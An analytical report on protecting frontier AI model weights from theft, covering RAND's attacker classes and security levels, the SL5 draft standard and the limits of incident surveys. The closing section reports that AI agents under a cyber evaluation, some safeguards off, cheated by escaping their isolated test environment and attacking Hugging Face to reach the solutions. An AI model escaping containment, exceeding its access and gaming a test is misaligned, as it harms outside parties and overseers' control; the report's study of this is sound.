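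Customers of cloud services that let many companies run their own containers on shared AI chips were the most exposed, because one customer could have taken over the machine and read or altered the others' data and models. A developer that runs only its own containers on its own cluster was less exposed, though an intruder with one researcher's account might have been able to submit a malicious container as a job. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, and operators who could not update at once could switch off the vulnerable helper. Wiz advised against relying on containers alone to separate customers and recommended adding a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which gives each customer a separate operating system.

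This shows that a flaw in cluster software can give an intruder direct access to model weights. Researchers found and reported the flaw, so it is not evidence of how often intruders reach weights this way. Few intrusions at AI companies have been described publicly in enough detail to help answer that question, though the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is an exception.

### Why AI may make flaws cheaper to exploit

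People who hold this view expect software flaws to matter more over time, because AI models are getting good at finding and exploiting them. According to Verizon, by April 2026 the leading experts in the field were closely watching AI's results in finding flaws and writing exploits. Verizon also mentions VoidLink, a set of malicious tools that an AI agent wrote in six days. Google Cloud describes an intrusion in which attackers used language models to automate collecting credentials, and moved from a developer's own machine to full control of the victim's cloud account in less than 72 hours.

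Neither case shows what an attack on a well-guarded cluster would require. Defenders monitoring the cluster can notice an intrusion and cut it off, and a model's safeguards may stop it from helping an attacker.

Still, attempts could become cheap enough for an attacker to make many of them. If AI cut the cost of an attempt to $2,000 (an invented figure), a thousand attempts would cost $2 million, a small fraction of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

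Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but they still have to fix what they find. Verizon advises organisations to prepare for a large number of patches as AI finds more vulnerabilities. The typical organisation already took longer to patch when its list grew from 11 flaws to 16. Even software makers with mature development processes typically took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws they had found in their own code, for the most common categories of flaw.

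Breach records so far offer little direct support for the forecast, partly because they are old. Verizon's cases end in October 2025, before the latest models were released. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its findings, Kutscher (2026) did not consider 2025 to be the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Verizon also worked with Anthropic, which develops Claude, to study 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the methods of getting into a network that these users sought Claude's help with, 44 per cent involved phishing and 32 per cent involved exploiting vulnerabilities. The users mostly wanted help with well-known techniques, and less than 2.5 per cent of the techniques were rare.

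Attackers sought AI's help with phishing more than with any other way in, yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in years, which is a reason not to extrapolate too quickly. Exploits may turn out differently, because a better-written email still has to persuade a person, whereas a working exploit succeeds against every unpatched copy of the program that the attacker can reach. AI could therefore add more breaches by writing exploits than it has by writing emails, but the breach counts do not yet show this.

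### Whether patching can stop a zero-day

Intruders exploit many flaws before a patch exists, so prompt patching cannot stop every attack. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were all exploited as zero-days. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. If that is the normal pattern, a developer could install every update within an hour of its release and still be too late to prevent a break-in.

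The average does not show how long attackers keep using a flaw. In the SAP case, Google researchers found that at least four groups had probably exploited the flaw before SAP released its fix in April 2025. Six more groups exploited it afterwards, and installing the fix promptly would have kept those six out. Attackers also keep using old flaws for years. Verizon looked at 991 vulnerabilities on CISA's list with recent signs of exploitation and found that nearly half were under attack almost every day. Four-fifths of that group dated from before 2024. Google Cloud also found that most exploits in its customers' systems used known flaws.

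Patching therefore stops many intruders, but stopping the rest requires other defences. Google Cloud recommends filtering out malicious requests at the edge of the network within 24 hours and installing the full patch within 72. The filter gives defenders time to install the patch, but nobody can write it without knowing about the flaw. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) recommends measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw, such as strictly isolating internet-facing servers and monitoring the traffic of devices that cannot run security software.

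Limiting account permissions helps in the same way. An intruder who gets in through a zero-day often lands on a machine with few privileges and has to gain more. In a set of incidents that Verizon could examine in detail, more than four in five intruders gained further privileges without exploiting another vulnerability. They took passwords from a computer's memory, for example, or used overly generous permissions. At 16 per cent of the organisations in a separate assessment, an intruder with an ordinary account had roughly an 80 per cent or better chance of taking over a key administrator account or system. A developer that tightens permissions makes a zero-day less useful to an intruder, whichever program it is in, and also does much of what people who put configuration first recommend.

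This works less well against patient spies. Mandiant describes intruders who hide a program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment and virtualisation systems that ordinary security software doesn't cover. They stayed for an average of 393 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, which erases any record of how the intruders got in. Over 393 days, someone could copy a two-terabyte model at less than half a megabit per second. Few networks would flag such a slow transfer unless they restricted where the servers holding the weights can send data.

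## The view that defences should be built for the most capable attackers

Breach reports and operator surveys cover organisations of every kind and count only the attacks that somebody noticed. A company with a frontier model may attract intruders who would never target a hospital or a shop. People who worry most about espionage therefore start by asking who would want the weights and what those attackers can do, then choose defences to match.

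Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this approach in the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*. They argue that detected attacks are a poor guide to what states can do. Most intrusions by highly capable groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

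Companies can also underestimate the risk of an attack if they judge it by what the attack would cost. Suppose a flaw that lets an attacker take over a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already owns such a flaw can use it again for very little.

The argument about secrecy is right that a count of detected attacks is too low, since it leaves out undetected ones. But the argument doesn't show how many are missing, and outsiders cannot check attacks that remain secret. RAND responded to this problem by asking people who might know.

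### How RAND compiled its list

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government national-security specialists and six came from the security industry. The others were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats.

From these interviews and published sources, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or routes that could help someone steal weights. They sorted the routes into nine categories:

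- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching isolated data or networks
- physical entry
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means recruiting, coercing or planting people

For each route, the researchers looked for a case where it had worked against a real system. If they found none, they still included the route if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. According to RAND, attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 routes in practice. Most of those attacks had targets other than model weights, so they show that the routes work but not how often attackers use them to steal weights.

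### Five classes of attacker

RAND defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes an operation rather than a country or a group, so the same spy agency could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
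| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
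| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise |

OC3 covers two very different kinds of attacker. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

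The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They run only a handful of OC5 operations, so a company that prepares for OC5 is assuming that its model would be among the world's most wanted targets.

### What the scores mean

The experts estimated how likely an operation in each class was to succeed by each route, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The estimates are for an attack on an average technology company with ordinary commercial security. "Success" means real progress towards the weights, even if other barriers remain. The scores therefore do not measure the chance of stealing a model from a frontier developer.

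| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A bribed or coerced insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A compromised supplier of services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Installing security updates removes an opening for all five classes of attacker. Even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting an unpatched flaw, partly because free tools can test a system for many known flaws.

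Bribery and extortion are almost useless to the two weakest classes of attacker, OC1 and OC2, but their chance of success rises to 60 to 80 per cent at OC3. A lone hacker with $10,000 has little to offer a well-paid engineer and few means of frightening one, while a syndicate has more money and more means of intimidation. Software updates do not prevent bribery or extortion, and a company that planned only for OC1 and OC2 could reasonably ignore both threats.

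The chance of success rises more steadily for supply-chain attacks, passing 80 per cent at OC4. In these attacks, the attacker gets in by compromising a product or service that the developer already trusts. This usually takes preparation, which favours organised groups.

Misconfiguration is different because extra resources help attackers very little. The score never goes above 3, probably because even an agency that can buy a zero-day cannot make a developer's engineers leave a folder open. A score of 3 still means a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, which is worrying.

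An amateur scores above 1 on only ten of the table's 38 routes, while an OC5 operation scores 5 on twenty. On nine routes, every class up to OC3 scores 1 and at least one class of state operation scores higher, although RAND's text gives the number of such routes as eight. They include placing a spy among job candidates, getting past physical access controls and reading secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Defenders who fix whatever causes the most breaches would have little reason to prepare for these routes.

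Each score also describes a single operation. If one attempt has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, three independent attempts have about a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) of at least one success. Repeated attempts on the same company are rarely independent, but a valuable model could attract attempts by several states at once.

### What each security level adds

RAND matched the five classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The researchers first assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the matching attacker scored above 1 on the route the measure blocks. They then adjusted these assignments with the experts. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

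- **SL1** relies on what modern platforms and cloud providers already offer, such as multi-factor sign-in, access logs, regular updates and commercial security products.
- **SL2** applies good practice everywhere. Weights stay on servers and off laptops, the company tracks every copy, and outsiders test its defences. Insiders are outside the scope of this level, though RAND calls them one of its biggest remaining risks.
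- **SL3** assumes that the attacker already has some access. Fewer people can reach the weights, and they do so through software that makes copying difficult. The company also runs an insider-threat programme and has two independent layers of security, so that one failure is not enough.
- **SL4** no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights while a processor is using them, even from the machine's administrator. There are four independent layers.
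- **SL5** keeps weights that are not serving the public on a network with no outside connections. Nobody enters unsupervised, and software and hardware come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. There are eight independent layers.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that no one could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. It suggested that developing and installing the missing measures might take five years.

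### Why the highest level takes years

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to shorten that wait. It wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is a first draft of the requirements for SL5. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

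The draft covers only the measures that take longest to put in place. Buildings come first, because continuous secure walls, floors and ceilings and shielding against electromagnetic leaks are best built in from the start. Chips also take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs generally don't aim to resist physical attack. A developer that wants different chips has to influence the manufacturer before the design is final.

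Within the isolated network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other measure fails.

At an illustrative limit of 50 kilobits per second, two terabytes would take about ten years to transfer out. The same connection could carry roughly 1,000 words of English a second, which might be enough for a research group but far too little for a public service with millions of users. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

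Thiergart and colleagues avoid part of the problem by designing for internal use. Their main case is a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more for its own research than as a product. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though the first draft has no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

More money may not solve some of the difficulties. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a leading state. If no one can secure the links, companies would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

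Data-centre standards offer limited help. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that, outside classified sites, existing standards rarely call for enough protection against electromagnetic leaks. NIST, the American standards agency, has since published a draft threat and gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

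Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, wants the US government to pay for much of the work. He argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He proposes small pilot sites that run finished models, followed by full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars. He thinks companies will underinvest if left alone, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and lose ground to rivals if they spend heavily on security.

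The task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of its engineers by the research programme MATS.

### What RAND's 2026 report changes

In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scheme from weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Stolen weights let a thief run one model straight away, while a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

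Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker and the existing security levels for weights, and added five insight security levels. Because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, a company that wants to protect a method must also protect the models that embody it. It can still choose different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

The list has 44 attack vectors. Six of them, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out in conversation, are specific to insights. A limit on outgoing data does little to protect insights, because an employee can remember a valuable idea. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of it.

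The experts in this study rated several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, misconfigurations and software supply chain attacks. These routes work mainly because of defenders' mistakes and require little skill from the attacker. This brings RAND somewhat closer to those who would start by securing settings and credentials. The comparison with 2024 is loose, though, because the new ratings concern insights and the researchers converted them from yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale.

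### What developers say of their own level

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on weight security in 11 developers' policies. Two leading developers have described their targets in terms that can be compared with RAND's levels.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its safety framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, says the company now applies "Security Level 2+" to the risk of misuse. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Nevo had criticised an earlier version of the framework for stopping at SL2, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

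Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set a standard called ASL-3, under which weights should be "highly protected against non-state attackers". A revision that month excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. This made the standard narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the industry recommendation names RAND's SL4, and objects that if the industry needs SL4 to be safe, anything less from Anthropic is presumably insufficient. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that acted alone might fall behind.

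Google's SL2+ and Anthropic's ASL-3 are both meant to defend against attackers less capable than a state. Both are also targets described by the companies themselves, which is weaker evidence than a test by outsiders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. It forecasts that, on the present path, AI will be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches that level.

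### Whether expert judgement is good enough

RAND's scores are expert opinions, not measurements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers used what they call a "center of mass" of expert opinion. They discarded claims that contradicted known cases, which keeps the scores from being too low where attacks have come to light, but there is no comparable check on scores that are too high.

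The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about almost everything concerning the strongest attackers and the higher security levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are largely a waste of money if the first group is right, because SL3 is enough, and they are also a waste if the second group is right, because even they could not seriously hinder such an operation.

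Defenders of the approach can answer that relying on breach counts is worse, because the counts contain very little about OC5 operations and would lead a company to plan as if those operations did not happen. That is a good reason to take the top classes seriously, but it gives much less reason to trust the difference between a 4 and a 5, or to believe that eight layers are enough where four are not.

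### What it would cost research

High security slows people down. The draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding inside a weight enclave, so a researcher who wants to examine a model's internal workings has to write a program, wait for it to be tested and signed, run it, and start again when it fails. RAND found that the most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that greatly reduce productivity and collaboration.

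Thiergart and colleagues reduce the burden by moving most work out of the enclaves to other parts of the isolated network, where people and AI models can run experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code. Nevo replies that a country can develop the tools for SL5 now, which does not in itself slow anyone's research, and decide later whether to use them.

That answers the objection to preparing for SL5, but not the objection to switching it on. A company that switched it on while its rivals did not would be the only one delayed, which is the same competitive problem that Anthropic raises.

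### Basic failures in the meantime

A developer planning shielded buildings may still have a storage link that anyone can open. People who prioritise fixing configuration or credentials could fairly object to spending anything on SL5 before that link is secured.

RAND mostly agrees with them. It advises companies to bring one security level to maturity before paying for the next, and SL1 and SL2 are largely ordinary good practice. They include frequent updates, strong sign-in, monitoring of settings and training on configuration errors, all of which Uptime's surveys or Verizon's breach data would also justify. Even the urgent steps that RAND thought most developers could take within about a year begin with a threat plan, fewer copies of the weights and fewer people with access.

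The exception is a company that may need a high security level within a few years. RAND advises it to start on the measures that take a long time while it is still finishing the basics, because it cannot order a secure building or a redesigned chip at short notice. This advice is hard to follow because the slow measures and the basics, though they need partly different people, compete for money and managers' attention.

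Basic security measures remain important as attackers become more capable. A less secure extra copy of sensitive data scores 2 for an amateur and 5 for both classes of state operation.

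## What the incident surveys count and what they miss

Data-centre operators attribute most of their incidents to problems with software, settings and networks, while breach investigators find an attacker behind nearly all of theirs, mostly because the two groups count different events. Neither group would reliably record a theft that nobody noticed.

### An answer list without attacks

Uptime Institute's *Weak security processes can increase impact of failures* (2024) defines an incident broadly enough to include a system error that keeps legitimate users out of a critical system. If a power cut took down the server that checks passwords and engineers could not log in for two hours, Uptime would count that as a cybersecurity incident. Verizon would not count it as a breach, because nobody obtained any data.

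Operators seem to have reported many power and cooling failures. Among operators that had an incident, 28 per cent listed power as one of the most common causes and 19 per cent listed cooling, though a cooling failure rarely gives a thief a way in.

The list of possible causes was a bigger problem, because in 2024 it did not include a plain "cyberattack". The nearest answer was "outage that resulted in a cyberattack", meaning that the outage came first and gave an attacker an opening. In a ransomware incident, the attack usually causes the outage. Only 3 per cent of operators chose the listed answer as a common cause, and about 4 per cent chose it as the primary cause of their worst incident.

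An operator that had suffered a ransomware attack therefore had to file it under another cause. It could choose "IT software" if the intruders used an unpatched program, or "network configuration" if they came through a misconfigured firewall. It could also choose "other", but Uptime Institute left those answers out of its chart of common causes. An unknown number of attacks are probably counted under software and network causes, so the 3 per cent does not measure the share of incidents that were attacks.

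In 2025 Uptime added "cyberattack" to the list, and 23 per cent of all operators chose it, or 33 per cent of those with an incident. Because earlier surveys did not offer this answer, the result does not show that attacks rose elevenfold. Another 15 per cent of all operators chose "unauthorised access", which was also new. Between 33 and 54 per cent of operators with an incident chose at least one of these answers, depending on how many chose both. Some of the unauthorised access may have been innocent, such as an employee opening the wrong folder.

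The 2025 categories still overlap. Operators who blamed software could then give malware as the underlying problem, and those who blamed a supplier could choose supply-chain attacks or insiders at the supplier. An attack can therefore still be recorded under "software" and not under "cyberattack".

The 2024 answers therefore do not support the claim that attacks on data centres are rare, and the 2025 answers are evidence against it.

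### Frequent trouble crowds out rare trouble

Uptime let operators name at most three common causes. An operator might have twelve software lockouts, six network errors, four disk failures and one theft of customer files in three years. If it followed the instructions, it would tick software, network and hardware, and the theft would not appear in the results. The question works well for finding everyday problems but poorly for finding an event that a company might suffer once.

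The samples are also small enough to make the rankings uncertain. If the 388 operators who answered in 2025 were a random sample, chance could move each share up or down by four or five percentage points. Software's lead over cyberattacks, 29 per cent to 23, would then be about as large as chance could produce. The follow-up questions had only 78 to 96 answers, so their margins of error would be ten or eleven points.

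Of the 96 operators who answered the follow-up question about software, 52 per cent chose configuration or change management and 47 per cent chose patch management, a difference of about five operators. The survey therefore cannot settle whether fixing settings or patching should come first. The operators also chose whether to answer the online survey, so they were not a random sample, and the real uncertainty is larger than these margins.

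Uptime Institute's survey may also miss intrusions because of who answers it. A facilities manager will know about a cooling failure but may never hear of an intrusion that the security team and lawyers handled quietly. In the 2025 breakdown by job, 23 per cent of respondents were senior executives and 19 per cent were consultants, though most of the consultants probably did not answer the incident questions, since Uptime describes those answers as coming from operators. Design engineers and managers of critical facilities, such as power and cooling, made up 14 per cent each, and IT managers 8 per cent. Uptime lists no security role, although security staff may be among the 14 per cent marked "other".

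Few respondents are likely to run anything like a frontier training cluster. In the Uptime Institute's 2025 global survey, about a third of data-centre owners and operators did some AI training or ran trained models, and much of this work was at an early stage.

### Breaches that stop nothing

Uptime also tracks outages reported in the news, on social media and in company statements, and has details of 122 from 2025. Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of these public reports as poor, and generally leave out breaches, except those that can interrupt a service completely.

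Attacks are prominent even in this collection. Three of the ten major outages of 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues describe were ransomware attacks, on Marks & Spencer, Jaguar and the technology distributor Ingram Micro. The attack on Jaguar began with an employee's stolen credentials, stopped manufacturing for five weeks and cost an estimated £1.9 billion. According to Computer Weekly's *Datacentre outages decreasing in frequency, Uptime Institute Intelligence data shows*, ransomware was the leading cause of major public outages in Uptime's analysis a year earlier, while power was the leading cause of the outages that operators reported themselves. Uptime Institute's *Cybersecurity and the cost of human error* (2025) reports that cyber incidents caused twice as many outages in 2024 as the average for the previous four years.

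Intruders got into Ingram Micro with stolen credentials for its remote-access system and threatened to leak 3.5 terabytes of customer data, which is more than a trillion-parameter model takes up. Uptime lists the case because Ingram Micro shut down its core systems and could not process orders. If the intruders had copied the same files and kept everything running, Uptime would probably have left the case out.

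### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median dwell time, the period between a break-in and its discovery, at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean operatives had obtained IT jobs at the victim organisation. Copying two terabytes takes a steady 13 megabits per second over 14 days, or 1.5 megabits per second over 122 days.

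These figures leave out every undiscovered intrusion, because investigators can't measure the time to discovery until an intrusion is discovered. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies and 60 of them find out. The median for those 60 might be 14 days. The median for all 100 would be about the time taken by the 50th-fastest discovery, which could be months. Nobody can make this correction to the real figures without knowing what proportion of intrusions are discovered, and that proportion is unknown.

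The way victims find out is just as important for weights:

| Who first discovered or revealed the intrusion | All Mandiant cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Extortionists have to tell their victims about an intrusion to get paid, but someone who steals a model to run it privately has good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders may notice stolen data when a criminal offers it for sale, but they have much less to notice when the thief keeps the files. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on its own monitoring. The 52 per cent figure is mildly encouraging, up from 43 per cent in 2024, but it too describes only the intrusions that came to light.

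Monitoring can also miss the copying of data. Mandiant describes intruders who work from the virtualisation platform, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server. From there they can copy a virtual machine's entire disk without logging in to the machine, so its own security software has nothing to record. Some intruders also wipe logs. Missing records can also lead surveys to overcount thefts, because a company that cannot show what an intruder took may have to assume that data was stolen and disclose a theft that never happened.

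A stolen checkpoint would affect Uptime's 2025 results only if somebody noticed the intrusion, worked out that the intruder had copied the weights and told the person who fills in the survey. That person would then have to rank attacks among the three most common causes. If each of these four steps happened half the time, a figure invented for illustration, the survey would pick up one theft in sixteen. This is not evidence that many thefts have taken place, since operators would report close to none whether few had happened or many had gone unnoticed.

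### What the law makes telecom operators report

Incident reports that companies must file by law avoid some of these weaknesses. They describe individual incidents, so nobody has to recall three years of problems and pick the top three. Victims also don't choose whether to take part.

European telecom operators have had to report significant incidents to their national authorities for more than a decade, and the authorities send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analyses 188 incidents, the most in any year so far. A user hour is one customer without service for one hour, and the last column shows the average number of user hours per incident.

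| Root cause | Incidents in 2024 | Share | User hours lost | Per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 million | 4.8 million |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 million | 11.5 million |
| Natural events | 25 | 13% | 605 million | 24.2 million |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 million | 12.3 million |

System failures ranked first every year from 2012 to 2024, which agrees with what Uptime's operators reported. The reports also support Donnellan's point about change management. Faulty software changes and updates contributed to 29 incidents and over 500 million lost user hours, more than any other technical cause. The authorities classified 13 of the 29 as human error and the rest as system failures, so the line between those two categories is not firm.

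The 8 per cent figure for malicious action is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because it comes mostly from what the authorities chose to collect. They agreed to concentrate on outages, and 178 of the 188 incidents were outages. ENISA's form has a separate type for incidents that affect a service in other ways, such as a loss of confidentiality, and only four incidents fell under it. Most of the malicious cases had little to do with hacking, since seven involved cut cables, three arson and three cable theft.

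In the longer record of 1,930 incidents over 13 years, Naydenov and colleagues class 114 as malicious and attribute only 2 per cent of those, or about two cases, to the exploitation of a vulnerability. Spies and criminals have strong reasons to attack European telecom companies, so it is likely that more such intrusions occurred but rarely interrupted service, and that companies therefore had no duty to report them under these rules.

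ENISA's work on hostile activity gives a very different impression. *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* covers 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, and 77 per cent of them were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic. Only 2 per cent of the incidents caused by politically motivated hackers disrupted a service. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, also tracks hostile activity. In its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, espionage and prepositioning (gaining access for later use) was the most common motive, at 38 per cent. Both collections start from hostile activity, so neither can show what share of all incidents is hostile.

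### A ranking that changed in a year

ENISA's public database now holds reports from many sectors besides telecoms, and in 2025 malicious actions suddenly overtook system failures as a cause of the reported incidents. This change alone doesn't settle whether attacks are the leading cause of incidents.

CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), a critique by Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency response team, gives good reasons to doubt that the change in the ranking reflects a real change in incidents. Lendl thinks it probably has to do with NIS2, a European law that extends reporting duties to more organisations, though the published data cannot confirm this. In Austria, voluntary reports show a much higher rate of malicious activity than compulsory ones, so a change in the mix of reports could reverse the ranking even if the incidents themselves had not changed. Countries may also apply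 different thresholds, and reports of very minor incidents from one small country could outnumber the reports from several large ones. He concludes that the numbers are not fit for making decisions.

Belgian authorities received 635 notifications in 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than in 2024, and 556 of them were cyber-related. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) attributes the rise both to stricter reporting duties and better detection and to growing hostile activity. It does not say how much each contributed.

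### Which findings hold up

The finding that ordinary faults cause most disruptions still holds. Uptime's operators and Europe's telecom authorities reached it by different methods, and the telecom figures are consistent with it across 13 years. Bad changes to software and settings cause a large share of these disruptions. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern at AI training sites, but nobody has published a comparable count for them.

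The evidence cited for the claim that attacks are rare does not support it, because it comes from a 2024 questionnaire with no proper category for attacks and from telecom rules designed around outages. Verizon's and Mandiant's rankings of how intruders get in are still useful for describing detected intrusions. They cannot show how often attacks happen compared with other kinds of incidents, because both rankings draw only on security cases.

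So the datasets conflict much less than their headlines suggest. An operator can have ten outages from bad updates for every intrusion and still lose data only through intrusions. None of the datasets measures how often someone copies valuable files without being noticed. RAND's experts offered judgements about this, which the surveys neither confirm nor refute.

### A reporting rule that would settle more

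A common rule would have to record separately several facts that the present forms run together:

- whether the incident harmed confidentiality, integrity or availability
- whether anyone acted deliberately
- which weakness made it possible, such as a software fault, a wrong setting or a stolen password
- when it began, when somebody discovered it, and who that was
- whether the law required the report

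Each question needs an "unknown" option. Such a form would count a break-in through an open folder as both an attack and a misconfiguration. ENISA could then easily break down root causes by type of incident, as Lendl requested.

The reporting threshold matters as much as the form. Telecom companies report when enough customers lose service for long enough, which makes sense for telephones but would miss nearly every theft of weights. A frontier developer should report when someone without permission read the weights or could have. Under that rule, a storage link like Microsoft's would be recorded as an exposure with unknown access, even without proof that a stranger had used it. ENISA's form already has types for newly found vulnerabilities and near misses, although the authorities recorded only one of each in 2024.

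Developers would also have to report how many copies of their weights exist and for how long, because three exposures among twenty copies is a far higher rate than three among two thousand. The results would be hard to publish anonymously. ENISA can keep a telecom operator anonymous by pooling 188 incidents from across Europe, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company a figure described. A regulator might have to keep the details confidential and release only totals covering several years.

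Even a perfect form records only the incidents people notice. Developers could estimate how many they miss by having testers secretly copy decoy checkpoints and counting how often the security staff catch them. If staff caught four copies in ten, and developers had reported two real thefts, the best estimate of the true number would be five. That estimate would probably still be too low, since a capable state is likely to be harder to detect than the testers.

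## Whether attacks depend on ordinary faults: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A single attack could depend on several ordinary faults. An intruder might need a software flaw to get in, a stolen key to go further and an account with too many permissions to reach anything valuable. A company that corrected the account's permissions would then be defending itself against attack, even if its staff thought of the work as routine tidying. Surveys, however, list attacks, software faults and wrong settings as separate answers, and the three views about what to protect first mostly treat them as competing uses of the same budget.

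Testing this idea requires a step-by-step record of an intrusion. The best-documented intrusion at an AI platform happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share models and datasets.

### Five days in July

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They got out of a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the solutions.

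*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days without pay. They think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while Hugging Face describes an attempt to steal the solutions. Nobody at OpenAI directed the attack.

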